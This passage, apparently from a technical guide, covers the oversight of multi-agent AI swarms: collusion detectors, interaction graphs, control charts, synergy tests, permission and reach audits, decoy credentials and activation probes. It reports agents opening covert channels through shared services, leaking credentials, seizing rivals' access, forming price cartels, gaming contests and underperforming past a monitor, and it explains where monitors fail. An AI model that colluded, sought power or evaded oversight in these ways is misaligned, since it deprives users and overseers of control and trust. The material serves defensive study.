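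The simplest check on such a log is to count how often each pair of agents interacts. Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation framework includes a collusion detector that does this and penalises pairs with statistically unusual patterns. If an agent sends 100 messages and picks each recipient at random from ten other agents, each of them should receive about 10, with a standard deviation of 3. An agent that receives 25 stands out because that is five standard deviations above the expected number.

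Agents rarely choose recipients at random. A programmer and a tester that work on the same module have good reason to exchange many messages, and an orchestrator talks to every agent. The operator should therefore compare each pair's message count with the counts for other pairs in the same roles. Even then, counting messages misses collusion that needs only one.

### Searching shared services for unsanctioned channels

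An agent can turn any service that other agents also use into a message board, as OpenAI's agents did with a package store. Candidates include caches, code repositories, issue trackers and shared disks. An operator can search them in four steps:

1. List every service that more than one agent can write to or read from.
2. Log each write and each read, with the identity of the agent responsible.
3. Link two agents whenever one reads something that the other wrote.
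4. Remove the links that the task explains, such as a tester reading a programmer's code, and investigate the rest.

The links should cover only material that agents wrote. If the operator also counted public software libraries, one popular library would link every agent to every other.

Writes to a service that agents normally only read deserve particular attention. Agents routinely install software from the package store, but few tasks require them to upload anything to it. An agent left the first deliberate note in OpenAI's store in May 2026, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. That note could have stood out as an upload with no purpose in the agent's task.

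The operator also has to read what the agents wrote, because their exchanges can become more serious without becoming more frequent, as happened in OpenAI's training run. Text can also contain a hidden message, which an access log won't reveal even though it records who read the text.

Closing such channels is more reliable than watching them. The operator can make the package store read-only, give each agent its own copy of a cache, and erase shared storage between runs. Some channels have to stay open, since agents that build one product need a shared repository. These measures also don't cover public websites, where one of the agents in AISI's tests left offers of cooperation. An operator can log what its own agents post there, but usually not who reads it.

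### Interaction graphs

A problem that spreads through several agents is hard to follow in a list of messages. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the log into a graph. Each agent and tool is a node, and each message or tool call is an edge with a direction, a time and its content. The system builds one graph before the run, showing the interactions that the swarm's design allows, and a second during the run, showing the interactions that take place.

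An oversight agent, also called SentinelAgent, then checks the graph at three levels:

- At a node, it asks whether an agent or tool is behaving according to its role. A summariser that calls a payment tool is not.
- At an edge, it looks for messages that contain planted instructions or change a task without authority.
- Along a path, it looks for sequences of interactions that match a library of known dangerous patterns, even if each interaction looks harmless.

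When a path matches a dangerous pattern, the system checks the path's nodes and edges again with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the path to a person. A language model proposes the dangerous patterns, and security experts correct them. He et al. considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as dangerous, but rejected this because it would raise too many false alarms.

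SentinelAgent was tested on an email assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs several specialist agents. In the email assistant, both staged attacks used routes that ordinary replies can also take, so SentinelAgent could not identify them from the shape of the graph alone. It also needed the content, such as an unauthorised recipient in a call to the email tool. In Magentic-One, it traced a harmful action back through the orchestrator to the planted instructions that caused it.

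He and colleagues demonstrated SentinelAgent on working software, but they staged the attacks and report no detection or false-alarm rates. They say it can detect collusion, but the harmful instructions in their case studies came from outside the group, so the studies do not show whether it would detect agents that decide among themselves to cheat. SentinelAgent also depends on the quality of its rules, and because it relies on language models, a deceptive message may fool it too.

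A graph monitor can also learn what is normal without a library of patterns. According to *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), a method called GUARDIAN compresses the graph of a system and then reconstructs it. The parts it reconstructs badly are possible anomalies. This may reveal problems that no expert anticipated, but an unusual interaction can be innocent. The method may also miss misconduct that is common in the data, because common patterns can be easy to reconstruct.

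A graph monitor would have been useful against OpenAI's accidental swarm only if its graph had included the package store as a node. The agents were supposed to work alone, so the graph of allowed interactions would have had no paths between them. Any path from one agent to another through the store would then have been a violation, regardless of what the agents wrote.

### Watching agents and questioning them

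SentinelAgent mainly observes agents as they work. A passive auditor like this does not disturb the work, but it can judge agents only on the situations that happen to arise. An active auditor joins the conversation and can ask an agent why it changed a file, request evidence for a claim, or give it a small test.

Active questioning matters most when a fault stays hidden in ordinary work. *The Adaptive Interrogator*, by Khan, Zhang and colleagues, considers swarms that include agents from outside suppliers, any of which may be a trojan, meaning that its model contains a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden trigger. A passive auditor would have nothing to detect until the trigger appeared. The operator also cannot inspect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because the agent is reached over the internet. Khan and colleagues therefore look for trojans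 by talking to the agents, using questioning strategies that they evolve for the purpose.

Misalignment learned in training should generally be harder to detect than misalignment caused by an instruction. An auditor with access to an agent's context can read a harmful instruction there, and the agent may repeat it to other agents. Training leaves no such text, and the agent may be unable to describe the tendency it learned, so the auditor has to create a situation that brings it out. Many experiments on collusion use agents that researchers told to collude, so a detector tested on them may do worse on agents that learned to collude in training.

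Questioning agents also takes up their time and may reveal the auditor's presence. Astra wrote much less reasoning when its instructions mentioned a monitor, and an agent might likewise become more careful in its messages after an interview.

### Measuring what colluders gain

Messages can show that agents planned to collude, but not whether they carried out the plan or gained anything from it. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures both messages and actions. In one of its simulated tasks, agents act for software engineers dividing up tickets, the small jobs that make up a project. The agents differ in skills and available time. They discuss the tickets for several rounds, and then each claims one ticket or none. The team scores more for important tickets and loses points when two agents claim the same one.

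Because a formula determines the score, Nakamura and colleagues can calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. An agent's regret is the number of points it lost by not making its best available choice, given what the others chose. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. If four outsiders lost 4 points each and two suspects lost 1 point each, the coalition advantage is 3. A language model also reads the conversation and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

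The main experiment tested whether agents would collude without being told to. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it neutrally, and compared the results with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. In a second version, they also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. They tried both versions with 19 models.

| Change from the runs without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
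|---|---:|---:|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence of collusion, because chance would put about half of the 19 models above zero even if the channel had no effect. Across all models, the average coalition advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The collusion rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The private channel therefore reliably changed what the agents said, but these results don't establish that it changed their behavior.

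The change in the pair's messages may be fairly innocent. In one example, an agent uses the private channel to suggest that the pair avoid claiming the same ticket, which would also benefit the team. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. Giving the pair a second public channel with the same capacity would help separate the two effects.

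One model, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a gain in its actions when Nakamura and colleagues increased its runs from 10 to 50. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they chose this model because its earlier result was high, so the finding needs a fresh test.

The ratings of the conversations are also uncertain. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and Nakamura and colleagues compared the raters' rankings with the model's on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.67 on whether collusion occurred, but only 0.37 and 0.42 on more specific questions about tampering and manipulation. The human raters also agreed with each other less on the specific questions, so part of the difficulty is that people do not share a clear standard for what counts as collusion.

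An operator should not rely on the team's total score to detect collusion. In another experiment, agents in a simulated hospital were instructed to collude. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, it could usually gain an advantage while the whole team did about as well as in normal runs. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful. An orchestrator or an agent that assigns computing capacity has similar control over what others can do, so it deserves closer monitoring than a subagent that edits one file.

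Nakamura and colleagues also found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion. The checks are useful because the colluding agents did best with false claims that sounded helpful and were hard to verify.

All of these results come from simulations with short tasks. The method also requires a formula for the value of every possible choice and prior knowledge of which agents belong to the coalition, which are rarely available in a real swarm. An operator of coding agents could replace the formula with pass rates on hidden tests, and compare runs in which a channel is open with runs in which it is closed. An auditor who doesn't know the coalition's members could try all 15 pairs in a swarm of six agents, but would need the message log to narrow the search in a swarm of 1,200.

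### Control charts for a population of agents

An operator may have no suspects at all, only a concern that the swarm as a whole is changing. Factories use control charts to notice when a process goes out of adjustment. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt them to agents:

1. Put the same set of questions to every agent at regular intervals.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers.
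3. Compare the whole group's answers at different times, and reduce the differences to a single number for each time.
4. Raise an alarm when that number is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its average over a reference period.

With a limit of three standard deviations and normally distributed variation, about 0.27% of checks raise a false alarm. An operator who checked once a minute would get about four false alarms a day.

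The choice of reference period matters more. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to 10 of them changed over time. A chart with a fixed reference period raised repeated false alarms because the agents were learning the new answers. A chart that always used the latest 200 rounds adjusted to this learning, and the group mostly stayed within the chart's limits.

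The adjusting chart clearly detected an agent that suddenly began to give false answers. But in simulations of up to 100,000 agents, slow changes could become part of the baseline and spread widely without raising more alarms. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between tolerating legitimate learning and detecting slow corruption. An operator can ease this trade-off by also keeping a fixed chart and having a person decide whether a long drift has a good explanation. The largest simulations replaced the language model with a simple answering rule, so they are better evidence about the chart than about how real agents would behave.

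A chart can miss misbehaviour that was already present in its reference period. OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes in the package store since May, so a baseline from June 2026 would have treated some unauthorised communication as normal. Helm and colleagues drew their charts after each run had finished, but an operator monitoring a running swarm has to set the scale in advance, which also requires a period in which the agents behaved well.

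The chart also covers the whole group, so an alarm does not identify which agent caused the change. An operator could keep a separate chart for each agent, but 1,200 charts would together raise about three false alarms at every check.

### Coordination without messages

Agents can coordinate even if the operator finds no channel between them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for this with information theory, which measures how much one thing helps to predict another. The tests look for synergy, which is information that agents provide together but not separately. Suppose a light is on only when exactly one of two switches is up. The position of one switch does not help predict whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it.

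In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not send messages, did not know the size of the group and did not see the other guesses. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they did better if they took different roles.

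One of the tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is the contribution of agent k, and t is the round. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A positive S means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's contribution gives separately.

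To check that a result is not due to chance, Riedl shuffles the data and repeats the calculation. One shuffle reassigns guesses among the agents, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's own pattern but destroys coordination between agents. If the original score is no higher than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence of coordination.

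Riedl ran 600 groups with GPT-4.1. Only about 3.5% of them individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce. The combined evidence from all 600, however, had a probability below 10⁻¹⁶ of arising by chance. Weak evidence added up across groups, as the scores of the 50 agents did, but an operator who runs a single swarm may not have enough data to reach a conclusion.

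When the prompt gave agents invented personalities and told them to think about what other agents might do, the guesses of three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error. In groups without this instruction, such guesses generally did not. Yet the groups' success rates did not differ significantly. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's experiment to argue that researchers should test for synergy directly instead of inferring it from good group performance.

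The test has weaknesses as a detector of misconduct. It measures coordination of any kind, so a good team and a group of colluders can get the same score. It can also miss agents that simply copy each other. If ten identical agents each provide the same half bit of information about the next round, the formula starts with the half bit they provide together, subtracts half a bit for each agent, and gives −4.5.

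The third weakness is that coordination does not prove that a hidden channel exists. Riedl's agents had no such channel and coordinated through the feedback they all received. Copies of one model can also make the same choice independently, as Anthropic's agents did when they named their branches. An operator who suspects a channel could run the same agents on the same tasks in complete isolation. Any coordination that remained would come from the shared model and inputs, so a drop in coordination would suggest a channel. Riedl tested agents only on this guessing game, so the numbers may not carry over to agents that write software.

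### Naming the responsible agent

After an alarm about a group of agents, the operator has to find out which agent did what. He et al. distinguish failures that come from one agent or tool from failures that arise through a chain of interactions. To investigate a chain, the operator follows the graph backwards from the harmful result, checking at each step which message or file led to it.

Suppose a swarm publishes a software package that contains a secret key. The publishing agent uploaded the package without any reason to open it. The packaging agent included the file with the key because the orchestrator had told it to include everything. The agent that published the key is therefore not the one whose instruction caused the leak, and a report that names only one of them will lead to the wrong fix. Responsibility can also move between agents in deliberate misconduct, as it did on the July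 message board, where removing the founder after the first day might have changed little.

This research has yet to establish how accurate attribution is. In their case studies, He and colleagues traced the causes but did not measure how often their method identifies the right agent or step. Helm and colleagues' chart does not identify any agent, and Nakamura and colleagues assume the coalition's members are already known. Regret shows which agents did well, but an agent can profit from others' collusion without taking part in it.

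An operator could measure a method's accuracy by planting a fault in a swarm's test runs and checking whether the method identifies the agent and step responsible. The operator should report results for agents and steps separately, because identifying the agent is much easier. In a run with five agents and 100 steps, a random guess is right 20% of the time for the agent and 1% for the step.

Once a method identifies a suspect step, the operator can test whether it contributed to the failure by replacing it and rerunning the steps that follow. In Colosseum, a formula gives the result of the replacement immediately. With software agents, the operator has to repeat the run several times, because the same model may act differently each time. If the failure occurs in nine of ten runs with the original step and in one of ten with the replacement, the original step very probably contributed to it.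 If the failure occurs just as often with the replacement, either the method identified the wrong step or other agents would have caused the failure anyway.

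## Detecting power-seeking through permissions and resources

An agent that obtains an administrator's password can do more than before, even if it never mentions the password in a message or its reasoning. Operators can detect this change in records of permissions and resources, but to interpret those records, they need to measure how much power an agent has and how much its task requires.

### A mathematical definition of power

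Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model the world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it from state to state, and a reward function gives each state a number of points. The power of a state is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's current state, such as "holds a key to the test database".
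- R is a reward function, which stands for one possible goal, and R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ, so a value near 1 describes a patient agent.
- V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the agent would collect from s onwards if it pursued R perfectly.
- E_R is the average over many possible reward functions, drawn from a chosen distribution.

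The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). An agent with more options therefore has more power, even though the calculation assumes nothing about what the agent wants.

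Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" here means that if a reward function's rewards are swapped among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the choice with more options as favour the other choice. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will usually avoid it.

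These theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, so they don't apply to language models working on real software. They also give every swap of the rewards equal weight, although developers choose rewards deliberately. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality and finds the same tendency in many decision procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes.

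Even so, a trained agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on, and training shapes its goals instead of drawing them at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) acknowledges both points and argues that the incentive to seek power probably remains under some assumptions. One is that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. If training favours goals that include respect for permissions, the argument is much weaker. The theorems give operators a reason to look for power-seeking, but they are not evidence that any particular model seeks power.

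### Counting reachable systems

Nobody can calculate POWER for a company's network, because that would require a list of every possible state. The formula also doesn't account for permission, so an agent that rightly holds broad access scores as high as one that stole it. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test of power-seeking by AI system administrators, uses a more practical measure that compares the resources and permissions an agent acquires with the minimum its task requires.

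The number of systems an agent can reach is a good place to start. In an invented example, a subagent has to fix a failing test in an online shop's billing code. The operator gives it access to the code repository, the test server and the test database, and it needs all three. In an old settings file, it finds a key to the deployment server, which installs new versions of the shop. That server stores keys to eight production servers, the customer database and the log archive. The operator can calculate the agent's reach as follows:

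1. List the systems that the agent's credentials open.
2. Look for other credentials that the agent could read on those systems.
3. Add the systems that these credentials open, and repeat until the list stops growing.

| | Before the agent finds the key | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Systems its own credentials open | 3 | 4 |
| Further systems, through stored keys | 0 | 10 |
| Total within reach | 3 | 14 |
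| Systems the task needs | 3 | 3 |
| Excess | 0 | 11 |

A simple count of credentials would have risen only from three to four. POWER would also understate the change. If each system is one state in which the agent can settle, POWER rises from 3/4 to 14/15 (about 0.93), because each extra option matters less to an agent that needs only one good one. But the damage the agent could do keeps growing with every system. The excess count treats all systems alike, so an operator may want to give more weight to the customer database, or to the log archive, where an agent could delete evidence.

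The agent in this example may have opened the settings file for a good reason. The operator should replace the exposed key in any case, but has grounds to suspect the agent only if it tries to use the key.

Agents that communicate can combine their access. For example, one agent might be allowed to copy an encrypted backup of customer data, while another has the decryption key because it needs it for a different job. Neither exceeds its permissions, but together they can read the data. An operator should also calculate the reach of each group of agents that exchange messages. When an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the July message board, it extended the reach of every agent that read the post.

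### Records to keep

Reach is one of several signs of power that an operator can log.

| Record | Where to find it | Possible sign of power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable systems | Credential store, access logs | The agent can enter systems its task does not need |
| Accounts and roles | Identity system | The agent creates an account or raises its own rights |
| Computing capacity | Job scheduler, cloud bills | The agent uses far more than similar tasks require |
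| Running processes | Process lists, scheduled jobs | Something keeps running after the task ends |
| Followers | Message log, task assignments | Other agents take orders from an agent with no authority over them |

Azarm and colleagues divide power-seeking into self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. In one of their tasks, the agent has to create an account for an auditor who is allowed to read only certain logs. If the agent also gives itself unrestricted administrator rights, it has both completed the task and sought power. The records in the table would reveal this, but detecting concealment also requires a log of changes to the logs.

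An agent's followers are the hardest to count because its orders can look like suggestions. The operator can trace each piece of work back to the agent that first proposed it and calculate the share of work each agent proposed. In a designed swarm, most work should trace back to the orchestrator, so a subagent with a growing share is worth investigating.

### Narrow permissions, budgets and decoys

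*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that agents' access to tools be "narrow, temporary, auditable, and revocable". A task-scoped credential meets this standard because it gives access only to the systems one task needs and expires when the task ends. This limits damage and makes overreach easier to detect. If an agent tries to open the customer database with a credential that doesn't cover it, the system refuses and logs the attempt, whereas if every agent shared one powerful key, the attempt would succeed and look like ordinary work.

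Somebody has to decide what each task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a model rates whether each available tool can complete a task fully, partially or not at all. An operator could use such ratings to find the least powerful sufficient tool, and treat a request for anything stronger as a possible sign of power-seeking. A single refused request is weak evidence, since agents often try things that don't work. It is more worrying if an agent tries several other credentials after a refusal.

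Budgets do the same for computing capacity, running time and the number of subagents. The operator has to check the total as well as each agent's use. If 1,000 agents each use 10% more than planned, no single agent looks unusual, but the swarm uses as much extra capacity as 100 more agents would.

Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents flooded the system with automated requests, up to 30 per second, which made it nearly impossible for any of them to get work done. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. A request limit would have exposed the problem early, but it would not have shown that each agent was trying to get its own jobs through.

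A decoy credential is a key that looks genuine but opens nothing of value. The operator leaves it where an agent may find it and sets an alarm to go off if anyone tries it. Since no task needs the decoy, even one attempt is suspicious. Decoys would suit cases like the one in which Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. If the operator gives each agent a different decoy, the alarm can also reveal an unsanctioned channel. When agent B uses a key that only agent A could have seen, the key must have passed between them.

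Decoys produce few false alarms, but some are unavoidable. For example, an agent that audits security may test every key it finds to learn which ones still work. Decoys also fail to detect agents that never find them, recognise them as fake, or gain power without using a credential.

### Why legitimate work raises alarms

Much ordinary work looks like power-seeking. A backup agent needs to read almost every system, a migration agent creates accounts, and an agent that deploys a web service is supposed to leave a process running. Comparing each agent with others in the same role prevents some false alarms, but rare jobs such as emergency repairs have few similar cases to compare against.

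Using a language model to judge the context does not solve the problem. Azarm and colleagues found that their judges flagged too many harmless extra actions as power-seeking, so they had to revise the judges' instructions. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a similar result from SteerBench-Work, a test by Serdar and Mertayak in which models decide whether an agent's action may proceed. The models wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

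Violations are hard to detect partly because users describe permissions in ordinary language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an "authorization contract" for each test task, which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the specific actions that exceed the user's permission. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. To find such violations, the researchers compare files before and after the run, and a language model reviews the agent's actions.

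Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The test environment deliberately did not block the forbidden actions, because an agent can be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. A log of refused requests would therefore have missed these violations. Many violations of this kind, such as archiving emails when the user only asked for suggestions, have little to do with power, but the result shows how much a monitor can miss if it equates technical access with permission.

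Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others, though asking may not be the cause of the difference. Asking also helps detection because the user's answer updates the record of what the agent may do, so the monitor does not have to guess whether a new permission is legitimate.

### Agents that take power from each other

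According to Anthropic, in the experiment where three agents fought over a program's language, agents disabled each other's accounts and ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. Both actions leave clear traces in system logs. Some agents disguised these programs as harmless monitoring tools or as another agent's work, so an operator has to identify a process by the account that started it rather than by its name.

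One Mythos Preview agent noted that it could revoke its rivals' access. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed it against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable. A count of reachable systems might not have raised an alarm, because an agent that already had administrator rights needed no new credential to lock out the others. An operator should therefore raise an alarm when one agent reduces another's permissions, even if the first agent's own permissions stay the same.

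The alarm also has to come quickly, because most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. When an agent locked out its rivals and later relented, comparing permissions at the start and end of the run could have shown no change.

Agents sometimes gained control without changing anyone's permissions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest and let the winner choose the programming language. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents conceded and abandoned their own users' instructions. To catch this, a monitor would have to read the agents' reasoning or notice that two agents had stopped pursuing their assigned tasks.

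### Power through dependence

Permission records also tend to miss the power that comes from controlling something others need. Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, provides some examples. According to Futurism, its AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Anderson notes that it is almost the only multi-agent test in AI companies' published safety reports.

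Claude models have lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on withstanding hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that power-seeking returned in a later model, Fable 5. In one case, the model planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, Fable 5 was also the only model to initiate price-fixing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

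Agents do not always keep their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Agents may also coordinate prices without an agreement. In a separate pricing game, Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. An operator who wants to detect control over a market therefore has to check prices and supplies as well as messages.

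In a software swarm, an agent could gain similar leverage by becoming the only one able to maintain a component that all the others use. An operator can estimate this leverage by counting the tasks that would stall if the agent stopped. An orchestrator will have a high count by design, but a subagent's count should not keep rising without a reason. The vending results are only indirect evidence that coding agents would behave this way, since the simulation rewards agents for beating their competitors.

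### Groups that stop waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are corrigible on their own can become incorrigible as a group. In the paper's model, each agent can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. The person knows what each action is worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice. A lone agent prefers to wait if it is uncertain enough about its action, because the person will probably stop it from doing harm.

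The main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and the result is the average of their values, weighted by these shares. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the first agent's expected payoffs.

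| First agent's choice | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first prefers to wait, with an expected payoff of 0.49 instead of 0.48. If the second agent is active, the first prefers to act, because waiting would let the manager run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent then also does better by acting, with an expected payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.03. The only stable outcome is that both launch their campaigns without approval.

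The margins are tiny because the example sits close to a threshold. With this much uncertainty, and a person who errs this often, even a lone agent would stop waiting if it expected its campaign to be worth more than 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears when the values of the actions add up. This exception is fragile, since an agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 will wait if the values add up but act if doing both actions brings a bonus of 0.15. Changes to software often interact like this, since one patch can make another more useful or break it.

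The proof concerns two idealised agents that choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. Real agents might communicate and agree either to wait or to go ahead. Still, an operator cannot assume that a swarm will accept a pause just because each agent accepted one when tested alone. A better test is to pause the whole swarm while several agents are waiting for approval, then compare the times of requests, approvals and actions to find any agent that acted before it was approved.

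### Testing the detector

Most of these experiments measure how often agents seek power or overstep their permissions, not how well a detector would catch them. Anthropic's conflict experiment and Vending-Bench Arena describe how agents behaved. Zhang and colleagues do use detectors, but each one checks for a forbidden action specified in advance, and an operator usually doesn't know which action to look for.

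Azarm and colleagues gave seven models a total of 2,800 administration tasks, in some cases threatening to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. After using human labels to correct for the judges' errors, they estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. Cheating on the tests and resistance to changes of goal were more pronounced. To check that the judges could detect power-seeking, the researchers also explicitly told models to seek power, and the judges caught every case.

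That perfect score shows that the judges can recognise blatant power-seeking, but it is weak evidence that they can recognise subtler cases. The judges could also read each agent's full command log and stated reasoning, and each agent worked alone. SteerBench-Work counts both missed dangers and false alarms, but the models it tests judge one action at a time.

A more realistic test would use the logs of a swarm doing ordinary work, including migrations and emergency repairs. Testers would plant a known number of violations, such as an unneeded account, a process that outlives its task, or a set of credentials split between two agents. They would report recall for each type separately, at a 1% false-alarm rate, because a detector that catches every new account may still miss an agent that gains power by making others depend on it.

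## Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor that reads text can miss deliberate underperformance, as OpenAI's monitor did with Astra. But a model has to compute what it will do even when it writes nothing revealing. The model splits text into tokens and passes each token through a series of layers. At every layer, the token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that the next layer updates. If these numbers follow a different pattern when a model cheats, a monitor can look for that pattern.

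### From labelled examples to a score

A probe is the cheapest tool for this. A developer who wanted to detect hardcoded answers could build one as follows:

1. Collect trajectories in which the model hardcoded answers, for example on impossible tasks, and others in which it solved similar tasks honestly.
2. Run the text through the model and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle.
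3. Fit a weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, so that cheating gets high scores and honest work gets low ones.
4. Score a separate set of honest trajectories and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.

The score for one token is

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

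Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with the activation (2, 1) gives 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. If the next two tokens have the activations (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), they score 0.82 and 0.50. The average of the three scores is 0.73. If only 1% of honest trajectories average above 0.7, the developer can set the threshold at 0.7, and this trajectory raises an alarm.

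A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If all the cheating examples were puzzles and all the honest ones were web applications, it might learn to recognise puzzles. Mohsin and Rahman cite research which found that a deception probe's quality depends most on the choice of examples. They also cite other work noting that labelled examples of deception that nobody requested are rare.

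In a swarm, the probe runs on the same servers as the model. As each agent writes, the server computes a score and stores it with the agent's identity and the current step. One probe can cover hundreds of subagents if they are copies of the same model. Because the scores are numbers rather than verdicts, a group monitor can pool them.

### Long inputs

Averaging works badly on long trajectories. If the three suspicious tokens above appear in a run of 10,000 tokens and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.0502.

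In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes meant to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The results are therefore more informative about engineering probes than about detecting an agent's own misconduct. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones, including harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

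A probe can also use the highest token score instead of the average, but longer inputs are then more likely to produce a high score by chance. Kramár and colleagues eventually selected a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
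|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-token probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected ten-token probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The selected probe caught about 91% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but training was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

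### Probes compared with text classifiers

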